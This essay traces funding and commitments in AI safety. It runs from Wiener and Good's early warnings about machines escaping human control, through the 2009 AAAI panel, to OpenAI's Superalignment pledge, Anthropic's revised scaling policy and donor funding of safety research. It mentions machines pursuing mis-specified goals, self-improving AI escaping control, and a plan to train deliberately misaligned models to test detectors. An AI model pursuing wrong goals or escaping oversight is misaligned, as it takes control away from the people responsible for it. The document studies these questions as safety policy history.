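In the standard history, which Senator follows, there were two AI winters, one in the mid-1970s and another from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. Fortune (2025) counted "several". Haigh accepts only the later one, which he thinks lasted two decades.

Haigh's main evidence is the membership of the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery, the leading society for computer scientists. The group had 1,241 members when the Lighthill report came out in 1973, and 3,500 by mid-1978. The association grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. Haigh suspects that the story of an earlier winter comes from a few famous laboratories, whose staff lost the most funding and later wrote the memoirs.

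Membership is weak evidence of funding, though, because joining a society costs little and some of the people interested in AI worked mainly in other fields. Haigh does not dispute that the elite laboratories suffered, and he gives no total for what governments and companies spent. It is therefore safe to say that machine translation and a few large laboratories lost a lot of funding between 1966 and the mid-1970s, but not that total funding collapsed.

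There is less disagreement about the late 1980s, when companies and the American military cut their spending on AI. By 2010, English-language books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as they had at the peak. But in South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

### Wiener, Good and a program that played checkers

Warnings about losing control of machines are older than the term "artificial intelligence". In 1951, Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and that we should expect them "to take control" (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline of such arguments).

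Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, disputed the common assumption that a machine could do only what its makers had put into it and so would always remain under their control. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he pointed out that a checkers program had already learned to beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. He added that machines act faster than people can follow, so operators may understand what is going wrong too late to intervene.

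Wiener's practical examples are about badly chosen goals. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner by making more bottles than he could sell. If the rules for winning did not match what people wanted, a machine trained on war games might win on points while sacrificing everything its country cared about.

Arthur Samuel of IBM, the programmer who had lost to his own machine, answered Wiener in the same journal, *Science*, four months later. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic", he wrote, in a passage that Today in Science History reproduces. He argued that any intentions a machine seemed to have were those of its programmer. His argument does not address the bottle factory example, in which the owner asks for the wrong thing and the machine does exactly as asked.

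In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described a different route to losing control. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

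According to a collection of his sayings at organism.earth, Good also wrote that human survival depended on building the machine early, so he was not asking anyone to stop. The collection's version of his famous passage includes the promise but omits the condition that the machine be docile.

Wiener had no trouble getting attention. *Science* printed his argument, and U.S. News & World Report published a long interview with him, *Machines Smarter Than Men?* But none of the large programmes that Garvey and Haigh describe, from ARPA's early grants to the Strategic Computing Initiative, was designed to study how people might lose control of intelligent machines. Research money for that question was scarce in both booms and busts, and the first large set of grants for AI safety came only in 2015.

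Other warnings received more attention. Fear that computers would destroy jobs grew along with the early promises, and the US Department of Labor listed more than 800 publications on the effects of automation between 1956 and 1963. In 1964 President Johnson set up a national commission on the subject. Garvey writes that the fear faded in the late 1960s as it became clear that AI's pioneers could not keep their promises. This is the best example in AI's early history of a failed promise weakening a warning, although low American unemployment in those years may also have reduced the fear. In the 1980s, Feigenbaum's warning about Japan helped to win far more money, but that money was for building AI faster.

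### The 2008 to 2009 panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft convened a panel on AI's long-term future, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Horvitz was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, almost all of them established AI researchers, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz and Sebastian Thrun. The panel did not include the futurists whose claims it reviewed.

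The panel's three groups covered long-term concerns about control, shorter-term problems such as privacy and criminal use, and ethics and law. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had debated the risks of gene-splicing in 1975.

*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported that panel members were sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control. The group on long-term concerns suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. The members also agreed that more research on how to understand and verify what complex systems might do would be valuable. Some wanted work on a more precise definition of "intelligence explosion", an idea Good had introduced in 1965.

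The interim report never mentions an AI winter, but its reasoning does refer to past hopes for AI. Horvitz and Selman contrasted their position with that of the biologists in 1975, who had urgently needed to deal with fast-moving discoveries. They wrote that AI scientists openly called their own progress "somewhat disappointing" given the hopes of earlier years. The panel was therefore using the field's record as evidence of its speed, rather than rejecting a warning because it resembled earlier promises.

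Selman came closer to the second attitude in his later slides, *Intelligence Explosion*. He recalled that the risk warnings "came from outside AI" and that the panel had found them too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped".

Horvitz later proposed a permanent study of AI's effects on society, which Stanford agreed to host in 2014. In its founding memo, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he included loss of control among the topics and wrote that anxieties needed attention "even if they are unwarranted". He also asked whether such anxieties might slow or stop valuable AI research. He evidently wanted to protect the field, as the leaders of nanotechnology had, but he responded by proposing more study of the danger.

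### Why researchers dismissed the warnings

Samuel's case suggests that broken promises were not the main reason people dismissed warnings. He rejected Wiener's argument in 1960, early in the first boom and before the promises had broken. In 1964 he told *Fortune* that building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. After the cuts, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later concern as an "almost paranoid obsession" and his fears as "largely unjustified". Yet he was not disappointed in computers, writing in the same comments that they had far exceeded Wiener's expectations in handling information and would soon take over many more human tasks.

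A simpler explanation is that the machines could not do anything very dangerous on their own. XCON configured computers, and a checkers program could only play checkers. Selman notes that even Stanley, the self-driving car that Thrun's team built in 2005, drove "blind". Fifty years of argument had not changed AI researchers' opinions, but Selman reports that a good fraction of them changed their minds about five years after the panel, mainly because machines were finally beginning to see and hear.

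The weakness of existing systems explains why sceptics neglected safety research better than it explains why optimists did. Simon expected machines to match the human brain's problem-solving within a decade, so by his own forecast the question of control was urgent. Wiener had also argued that people needed to understand the machines before they became powerful. Weak systems justified a small budget for safety research, but not decades of almost no funding.

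The complaint about outsiders fits 2009 reasonably well. Horvitz and Selman named the futurist Ray Kurzweil as the best-known source of utopian predictions, and blamed novels and films for fears of robots. The complaint is less convincing for earlier decades. Turing and Wiener had helped create the science of computing, and Good had worked with Turing on wartime code-breaking. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, taught at MIT alongside some of AI's founders. Literary Hub's *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine* describes his alarm in the late 1960s at how readily people attributed agency to machines. His colleagues could not dismiss him for lack of expertise, although he worried more about users than about machines taking over.

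Warnings about AI were probably neglected mostly because the systems were weak. Broken promises mattered more by 2009, because researchers had seen fifty years of slow progress and expected more of the same. Their expectation was reasonable, but it proved wrong within a few years. Selman concedes that the field had not foreseen the success of neural networks, and that many researchers had stopped working on them.

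### The memory of the busts when money returned

Vassilis Galanos, a sociologist of technology at the University of Edinburgh, studied British AI as funding returned. For *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Galanos interviewed 25 specialists about 2017 to 2019, an uncertain period before longer-term investment became established in 2020 and 2021. The study also traces the promises and disappointments of the earlier booms.

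The history of failed promises had made the specialists wary of hype. They said it could damage their research because people might expect, or fear, more than the research could deliver. But they had to compete for grants, and many admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to win them. Some tailored their proposals to whatever the government currently wanted to support. Twenty-five interviews are too few to show how common this was, though people have little reason to make up such an admission.

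The specialists grouped excessive fears with excessive hopes, treating warnings as part of the same hype. Galanos found that public figures without technical expertise, such as the physicist Stephen Hawking and the businessman Elon Musk, had dominated public debate with visions of utopia or catastrophe. This repeats the panel's complaint about outsiders, but by then the complaint was only partly true because, according to Selman, many AI researchers had begun to take the prospect of human-level AI seriously around 2014.

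Galanos also objects to the phrase "AI winter", because it implies that busts recur like seasons. Joly made a similar criticism of Gartner's hype cycle. In Galanos's view, hype often moves from one social group to another instead of fading, and researchers rename their work and carry on. During the slump after the 1980s, for instance, work on neural networks continued as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition".

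Researchers still cite the busts as a reason for caution. Senator's first lesson from expert systems is that the AI community "should be careful about our claims", because excessive excitement led to cuts in research funding. He applies the same reasoning to safety, warning that if companies rush out AI products without understanding the risks, a disaster could kill people or lose money, and bring "onerous" regulation and a loss of research funds. On this view, researchers have a financial reason to prevent accidents as well as to avoid overpromising. Far more money is at stake now than in the 1980s. Senator cites more than $252 billion of corporate investment in AI in 2024.

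## OpenAI and Anthropic: safety commitments under the pressure to raise capital

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic took seriously a danger that earlier AI programmes had spent almost nothing to address. They promised that advanced AI would bring enormous benefits and that their organisations would build it safely. Both companies then needed billions of dollars for computing power, and each has since dropped, or reportedly failed to keep, one of its best-known safety commitments.

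### Promising benefit and safety together

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In its tax filing for 2016, which Willison reproduces, it said it wanted to advance digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2017 Sam Altman, a co-founder who later became chief executive, said OpenAI was a nonprofit because "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes this remark to argue against his later plans.

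In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and committed to doing the research needed to make AGI safe. It also expected to need "substantial resources". The charter's most unusual promise, which the policy database AGORA reproduces, was that OpenAI would stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a "better-than-even chance" of success within two years.

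OpenAI made both promises again in 2023. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* predicted that AGI would increase abundance and speed up the world economy. It also said that developers should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and that the most advanced developers might at some point have to agree to limit how fast they increased their computing power.

Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. They left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). They made Anthropic a public benefit corporation, a company whose board may legally put a stated mission ahead of profit. According to Contrary Research, Anthropic's mission is to ensure that "transformative AI helps people and society flourish".

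Anthropic argues that if it succeeds commercially while being careful, its competitors will have to become more careful too. It calls this a "race to the top". The argument is coherent, but it makes raising money part of the safety plan, so it is hard to say when the company should give up revenue or investment for safety.

### Why investors cannot easily test the promise

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) studied how the promise of AGI attracts so much capital in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*. Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023, and in April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion more, which the paper calls the largest funding round by a private technology start-up. Belsunces Gonçalves calls promises to transform civilisation at some undefined date "deep hype". Such promises are almost impossible to check in the present, so they can keep attracting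 money for much longer than ordinary hype about a product or breakthrough that people can soon judge.

In this account, the promise is protected by vagueness about what AGI is, what people will use it for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. Company leaders have given very different dates. In September 2024 Altman expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, in "a few thousand days". A month later Dario Amodei wrote that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, or much later. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly avoided the technical question by defining AGI as a system that could generate at least $100 billion in profit.

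The paper overstates how hard it is to test claims about AGI. In 2011, for example, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg made a fairly precise forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. Investors have also had real progress to judge, although Belsunces Gonçalves treats AGI as almost entirely speculative. In 2023 language models did little more than chat, and within three years they were writing and running code and carrying out long tasks by themselves.

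People don't agree on what would count as the arrival of AGI, so a safety commitment that depends on AGI is also vague. OpenAI had promised to stop competing with, and start helping, a careful competitor that came close to AGI, but someone at OpenAI would first have had to decide that a competitor was close enough and careful enough. OpenAI left that promise out of the new principles it published in April 2026, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

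### OpenAI's changes of legal form

In 2019 OpenAI set up a company, controlled by the original nonprofit, that could accept investment but capped investors' returns. This gave OpenAI access to far more capital while leaving the final decision on safety with a board that owed nothing to investors. OpenAI wrote in its 2023 essay that the nonprofit could cancel obligations to shareholders if safety required it.

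In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and several directors who had voted against him left the board. The dispute was more about whether the board could trust Altman than about any particular safety decision, so it was not a clean test of the governance structure. But it showed that legal control over the company gave the board little power once most of the staff were ready to leave.

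OpenAI then planned to end the nonprofit's control. The open letter asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. It cited Altman's 2023 testimony to Congress that some of the safeguards he now wanted to remove were important to the mission. OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025 and finished a different restructuring that October. Its business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the corporation's directors.

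The restructuring removed the cap on investors' returns, so they now have more to gain from rapid growth. However, OpenAI also agreed with the attorneys general that its directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when making decisions about safety and security. This legal duty is firmer than any imposed by the charter, which OpenAI wrote for itself and could change. The duty still relies on directors recognising that a commercial decision, such as how much computing power to give a research team, is also a safety decision.

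### A fifth of the computing power

OpenAI made its most specific promise about safety resources on 5 July 2023, when it announced a team called Superalignment. The team had four years to find ways to control superintelligence. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend).

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes a team's plan to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then use vast amounts of computing power to run that research on a much larger scale. Other AI systems would help to judge work too difficult for people to check. The team would search the models automatically for bad behaviour and its internal causes, and would deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests would detect them. The work needed a great many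 chips, so OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years.

Ten months later the team no longer existed. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that six people familiar with the team's work all said it had never received close to 20%. It got a much smaller amount through the company's normal quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

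Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and Leike resigned two days later. Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI then broke up the team and moved its remaining 25 or so members to other work.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, but they agreed with each other and with Leike's signed account. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and described an approach to safety that put more emphasis on testing models under development and less on theories about future ones.

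The wording of the pledge gave OpenAI considerable flexibility. One source said that nobody had told the team whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or very little until the fourth year. OpenAI had also dedicated the computing power to "solving the problem" and expected many other teams to contribute, so it could have counted their work. Technically, OpenAI could have planned to provide most of the computing power near the July 2027 deadline, but that is hard to believe because it disbanded the team that was supposed to use it.

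Even a generous reading of the pledge would have left safety with a rapidly shrinking share, because 20% applied only to computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose it had 100 units at that point and its total tripled every year. This growth rate is only an illustration:

| Date | Total computing power | Share if safety has all 20 units | Share if safety has 5 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
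| July 2023 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| July 2024 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| July 2025 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| July 2026 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The Human Genome Project's 5% for ethics grew with its budget, whereas OpenAI had promised a fixed amount that sounded like a share. A fixed amount might have been enough if alignment research did not need more resources as the newest models grew, but OpenAI assumed in its own plan that the research would need to scale up.

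Leike's complaint about "shiny products" suggests that product work crowded out safety work. Internal politics also played a part. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after the attempt to remove Altman. Sutskever had voted to remove him, and was the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments over its budget. Another source said the problem had existed from the start. Both accounts could be true, and they suggest that the team's resources depended heavily on one executive's standing.

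### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's best-known commitment was to pause training under certain conditions. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards for more capable models. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to protect it more strictly against misuse and theft. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise* quotes the company as saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advance faster than its safeguards.

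For a time the policy worked much as van Lente's promise-requirement cycle would predict, with a public promise becoming a target that staff had to meet. Anthropic (2026) reports that the need to reach the third level, ASL-3, pushed the company to develop better classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. The company activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version of the policy, and California, New York and the European Union later began to require such frameworks by law.

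In the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic changed that level's security standard so that it no longer had to protect its models against sophisticated insiders. It argued that theft by a few employees would add little to the risks ASL-3 was meant to address. In February 2026 it rewrote its whole safety policy and dropped the general commitment to pause.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies ended. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the danger became clearer, but they had mostly turned to competitiveness and growth. One company might also be unable to provide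 the strongest safeguards alone. The research institute RAND had described security good enough to stop the most capable states as "currently not possible".

The main argument, which Anthropic makes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cites "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

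Anthropic now separates what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. It promises to keep the ASL-3 safeguards, publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and set public safety goals that it does not treat as binding. Its recommendations for the industry include stronger protection against theft by states.

### How much did Anthropic give up?

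Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that the old pause was always conditional. A footnote in the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a catastrophe. The second version let it do so if a competitor was about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. By 2026 that condition described ordinary market competition fairly well. But Anthropic had let people believe the pause was binding, and Williams and Freund think it should have corrected them.

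They still consider the loss real. Under the old policy, releasing a model without the required safeguards would have damaged Anthropic's reputation, while a pause would have shown governments that the company believed its own warnings. A report in which the company admits an unacceptable risk and then justifies going ahead will not have the same effect. They also fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

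On balance, Williams and Freund accept the revision. Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, or kept it on paper and used the exception. Using the exception would have encouraged the company to understate how much risk its models added. They think it was better to drop the promise openly and publish more information. The blogger Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word, and that some of them dismissed all safety commitments by AI companies as worthless.

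Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good. The first situation is unlikely while several companies release similar models, and the second would not arise if even one competitor with such a model lacked strong safety measures. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

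Both promises also depend on deciding when a model is "highly capable", which has proved almost as difficult as recognising AGI. Before February 2026, one threshold was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Under the July 2026 version, the threshold is met if a model can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers for no more than five times what they cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.

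Doubling the pace of progress is a demanding test. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold improvement. Doubling that pace means two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). The company would not count this threshold as crossed if AI did much of the research but progress stayed at its old pace because other sources of improvement had slowed. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, and concedes that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize".

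It is unclear how far the need for capital caused the revision. Anthropic's stated reasons concern competitors, governments and the limits of its tests. But in AI, keeping up with competitors takes enormous investment, so competition and fundraising are hard to separate. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* dates Anthropic's confidential filing to sell shares to 1 June 2026, about a week after the company closed a $65 billion funding round. The revision came only a few months before both. This timing is consistent with Anthropic removing a promise that might have worried investors, but it is also consistent with the company's explanation being complete. There is no known equivalent of Commissioner Vance's private remark about the Lake Erie reactor.

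### "Not a safe AI company"

Criticism of Anthropic grew before its shares began trading in November 2026. In September a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, and pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities and its scaling policy.

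On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. They say the company uses "safety branding" to attract investors and staff although it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026) notes in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signatories rarely agree about AI. They include the safety researcher Nate Soares, the psychologist Steven Pinker, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

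An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried "to make safety something on which AI companies compete" and remained true to its vision. That statement does not answer the complaint about Anthropic dropping its pause commitment, though the company had defended that decision at length in February.

Anthropic's February revision did weaken its pledges about future models, as its critics say, and the contradiction over self-improving AI is also real. But "quietly" is unfair, since the company announced the revision in a long public post and keeps a list of changes to the policy. It also kept its existing safeguards. Anthropic responds that the world is safer if a careful company leads. Outsiders cannot test this claim, because they cannot see what competitors would have done without Anthropic. Its influence on other companies' policies is some evidence for the claim, but that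 influence could now lead those companies to weaken their policies.

Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with part of Coxon's criticism. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

### What share goes to safety?

Few reliable figures exist for the share of staff, computing power or papers that AI companies devote to safety. The 25 people on the Superalignment team in 2024 were only some of OpenAI's safety staff. Anthropic had 1,097 employees in 2025, according to Contrary Research, and more than 5,000 by November 2026, according to Nolan, but these totals don't show how many work on safety. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio and colleagues cited an estimate that 1% to 3% of AI publications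 concerned safety. That estimate covers the whole field, including universities, and companies do not publish all their research.

The share of a company's research devoted to safety would be hard to interpret if the company could relabel other work as safety, because much of the work that makes AI safer also makes it easier to sell. Businesses want models that follow instructions and do not embarrass them. Security that keeps a model away from terrorists also keeps it away from commercial rivals. A company with 1,000 researchers might have 50 studying how to control future systems, 150 testing and securing current products, and 200 training models to follow instructions. Its safety share would be 5%, 20% or 40%, depending on which groups it counted.

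How safety spending is defined matters for proposals to reserve a share of budgets for it. Bengio and colleagues urged companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use, arguing that safety deserves investment comparable to what companies spend on making AI more capable. That share is far more than the 5% for the genome project or the 10% that Maynard wanted for nanotechnology. The imaginary company would meet the one-third target under the broadest definition of safety spending but fall far short under the narrowest.

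Williams and Freund suggest a more modest commitment, in which Anthropic would set a minimum number of staff or level of investment for its published safety goals. This would be easier to check than a share of the company's total resources, because it ties the money to particular work. It would also avoid the objection, raised against the 10% proposed for nanotechnology, that a fixed percentage is arbitrary. But a minimum fixed in advance would shrink relative to a fast-growing company, as OpenAI's 20% would have.

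OpenAI's Superalignment commitment was a voluntary set-aside, and it failed with no agreed way to measure the 20% and no one outside the company who could require the company to meet it. A new set-aside would have to specify what counts as safety work and which year's total the percentage applies to, and give an outsider access to the accounts.

### Outside evaluators and three dismissals

Both companies have recently given outsiders more access, which is hard to explain if safety is only branding. In "An update on independent evaluators" (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it would give six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, access similar to that of employees. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the reports. About a month before its shares began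 trading, the company therefore accepted the risk of unfavourable findings.

OpenAI followed with "Our first phase of embedded assessments" (November 2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Unlike bank examiners, these evaluators have no legal power over the companies, which could presumably end the arrangements.

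Both companies also employ people whose main job is safety. Anthropic has separate teams for alignment science and for what it calls cognitive oversight, and the leaders of both teams publicly supported some of Coxon's claims while still working there. Anthropic promises in its current scaling policy not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI had required departing staff to sign agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticised the company. After the agreements became public in 2024, Altman said he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it.

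A dispute over the limits of this openness became public on 9 October 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. "OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks" (Associated Press, October 2026) reported both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

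The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

A company can have good reasons to protect confidential information even from an evaluator it trusts. Outsiders cannot judge whether these researchers exceeded reasonable limits without seeing the investigation's evidence. The agreements OpenAI signed the following month may make the rules clearer. But evaluators learn much from informal conversations with staff, and whichever account is right, employees who saw three colleagues lose their jobs may now say less to them.

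## Safety research paid for by AI wealth

Since 2015, a small number of rich donors have supplied much of the money that pays outside evaluators and independent researchers to question the AI labs. The earliest donors made their fortunes in electric cars, software and social media, but a growing share of the wealth donors can give is now stock in AI companies, especially Anthropic. Safety research outside the labs could therefore expand very quickly if investors keep believing in AI, and lose much of its funding if they stop.

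### The first donors

In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. That July the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 research projects, the first large set of grants for AI safety. Musk had no AI company at the time, but he helped found OpenAI at the end of that year and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

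Open Philanthropy, which had added money to those first grants, became the field's largest funder over the next few years. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the organization has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to global health, animal welfare, AI safety and effective altruism, a movement that tries to send donations where they will do the most good.

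Open Philanthropy's case for safety research rests on a forecast that AI companies also use to attract investors. Its 2025 *Request for Proposals* for technical safety work said that many AI researchers and developers now expected human-level AI within a decade, and argued that people should therefore prepare for systems that pursue the wrong goals. In this case, the promise of powerful AI made the danger credible, and funding for safety research followed. If people stopped believing the forecast, donors would have less reason to give to safety, and any AI shares they owned would probably be worth less too.

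### How much donors spend each year

Estimates of yearly spending are rough. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, estimated that around $50 million was spent on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide were directing "hundreds of millions of dollars a year" to AI safety, and expected the total to pass $1 billion soon. The two figures may not cover exactly the same work, but spending has clearly grown several times over.

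In October 2026, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a media researcher and critic of the AI safety movement, published a map of the movement's funding that adds up to a much larger number, $2.879 billion. Her total includes both past and projected grants, so it does not show what donors spent in any one year and cannot be compared with Hazell's figure.

Even careful estimates of safety funding differ because funders often award money for several years at once. If a group receives $36 million for three years, one analyst may count it all in the year of the award and another may count $12 million a year. Estimates also depend on whether they include policy work, training for new researchers and the labs' own safety teams. Large gifts of volatile assets also complicate estimates. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency that it valued at about $665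 million. Counting the whole gift in 2021 would make that year look like a peak in safety research, although the institute could have spent only a fraction of it by December.

Safety research has sometimes lacked grantmakers and projects more than money. Favaloro, who made grants for technical safety research at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of qualified grantmakers had held back its spending in the field. When the organisation looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. If Hazell's 30 to 60 people had to direct $1 billion a year, each would be responsible for $17 million to $33 million. Grantmakers under that pressure will tend to favour large, established organisations, because checking one grant of $10 million takes much less time than checking a hundred of $100,000.

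### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX briefly became another major source of money. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the best-known supporters of effective altruism. That February his foundation opened the FTX Future Fund, which planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion.

Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, puts the fund's grants at $132 million, including about $32 million for AI safety. The fund had reported the same total by mid-2022, and its website listed about $160 million by September, so the $132 million figure probably leaves out grants from the last few months. These totals include awards that the fund had announced but not yet paid in full.

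In early November customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and FTX could not repay them because it had lent much of their money to Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research. His fortune, which Bloomberg had estimated at about $16 billion, disappeared within days. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund probably could not honour many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

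When FTX went bankrupt, groups still waiting for their grants lost them. Those already paid risked having to return the money, because a bankrupt company's administrators can try to recover payments made before it failed, a process known as clawback. This could leave a nonprofit that had already spent its grant on salaries worse off than if it had never received one. Effective Ventures, the parent charity of several effective altruist organisations, agreed in 2023 to return about $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, a safety nonprofit, said it would give back a grant of $1.25 million. FTX's lawyers sought records from the Center for AI Safety about $6.5 million it had received in the months before the bankruptcy.

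Anthropic fared much better in FTX's collapse. FTX and Alameda had bought about $500 million of its shares, roughly 16 times what the Future Fund gave to AI safety. Because this was an investment, Anthropic kept the cash. FTX's administrators sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion and used the money to repay customers and other creditors.

Other donors filled some of the gap. Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost Future Fund grants, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gets most of its money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, offered emergency grants. But Open Philanthropy temporarily paused most new commitments in this area and raised its standards. More applicants were competing for its money, and a fall in technology shares that year had reduced its assets. There seems to be no full public account of how much of the lost funding these donors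 replaced.

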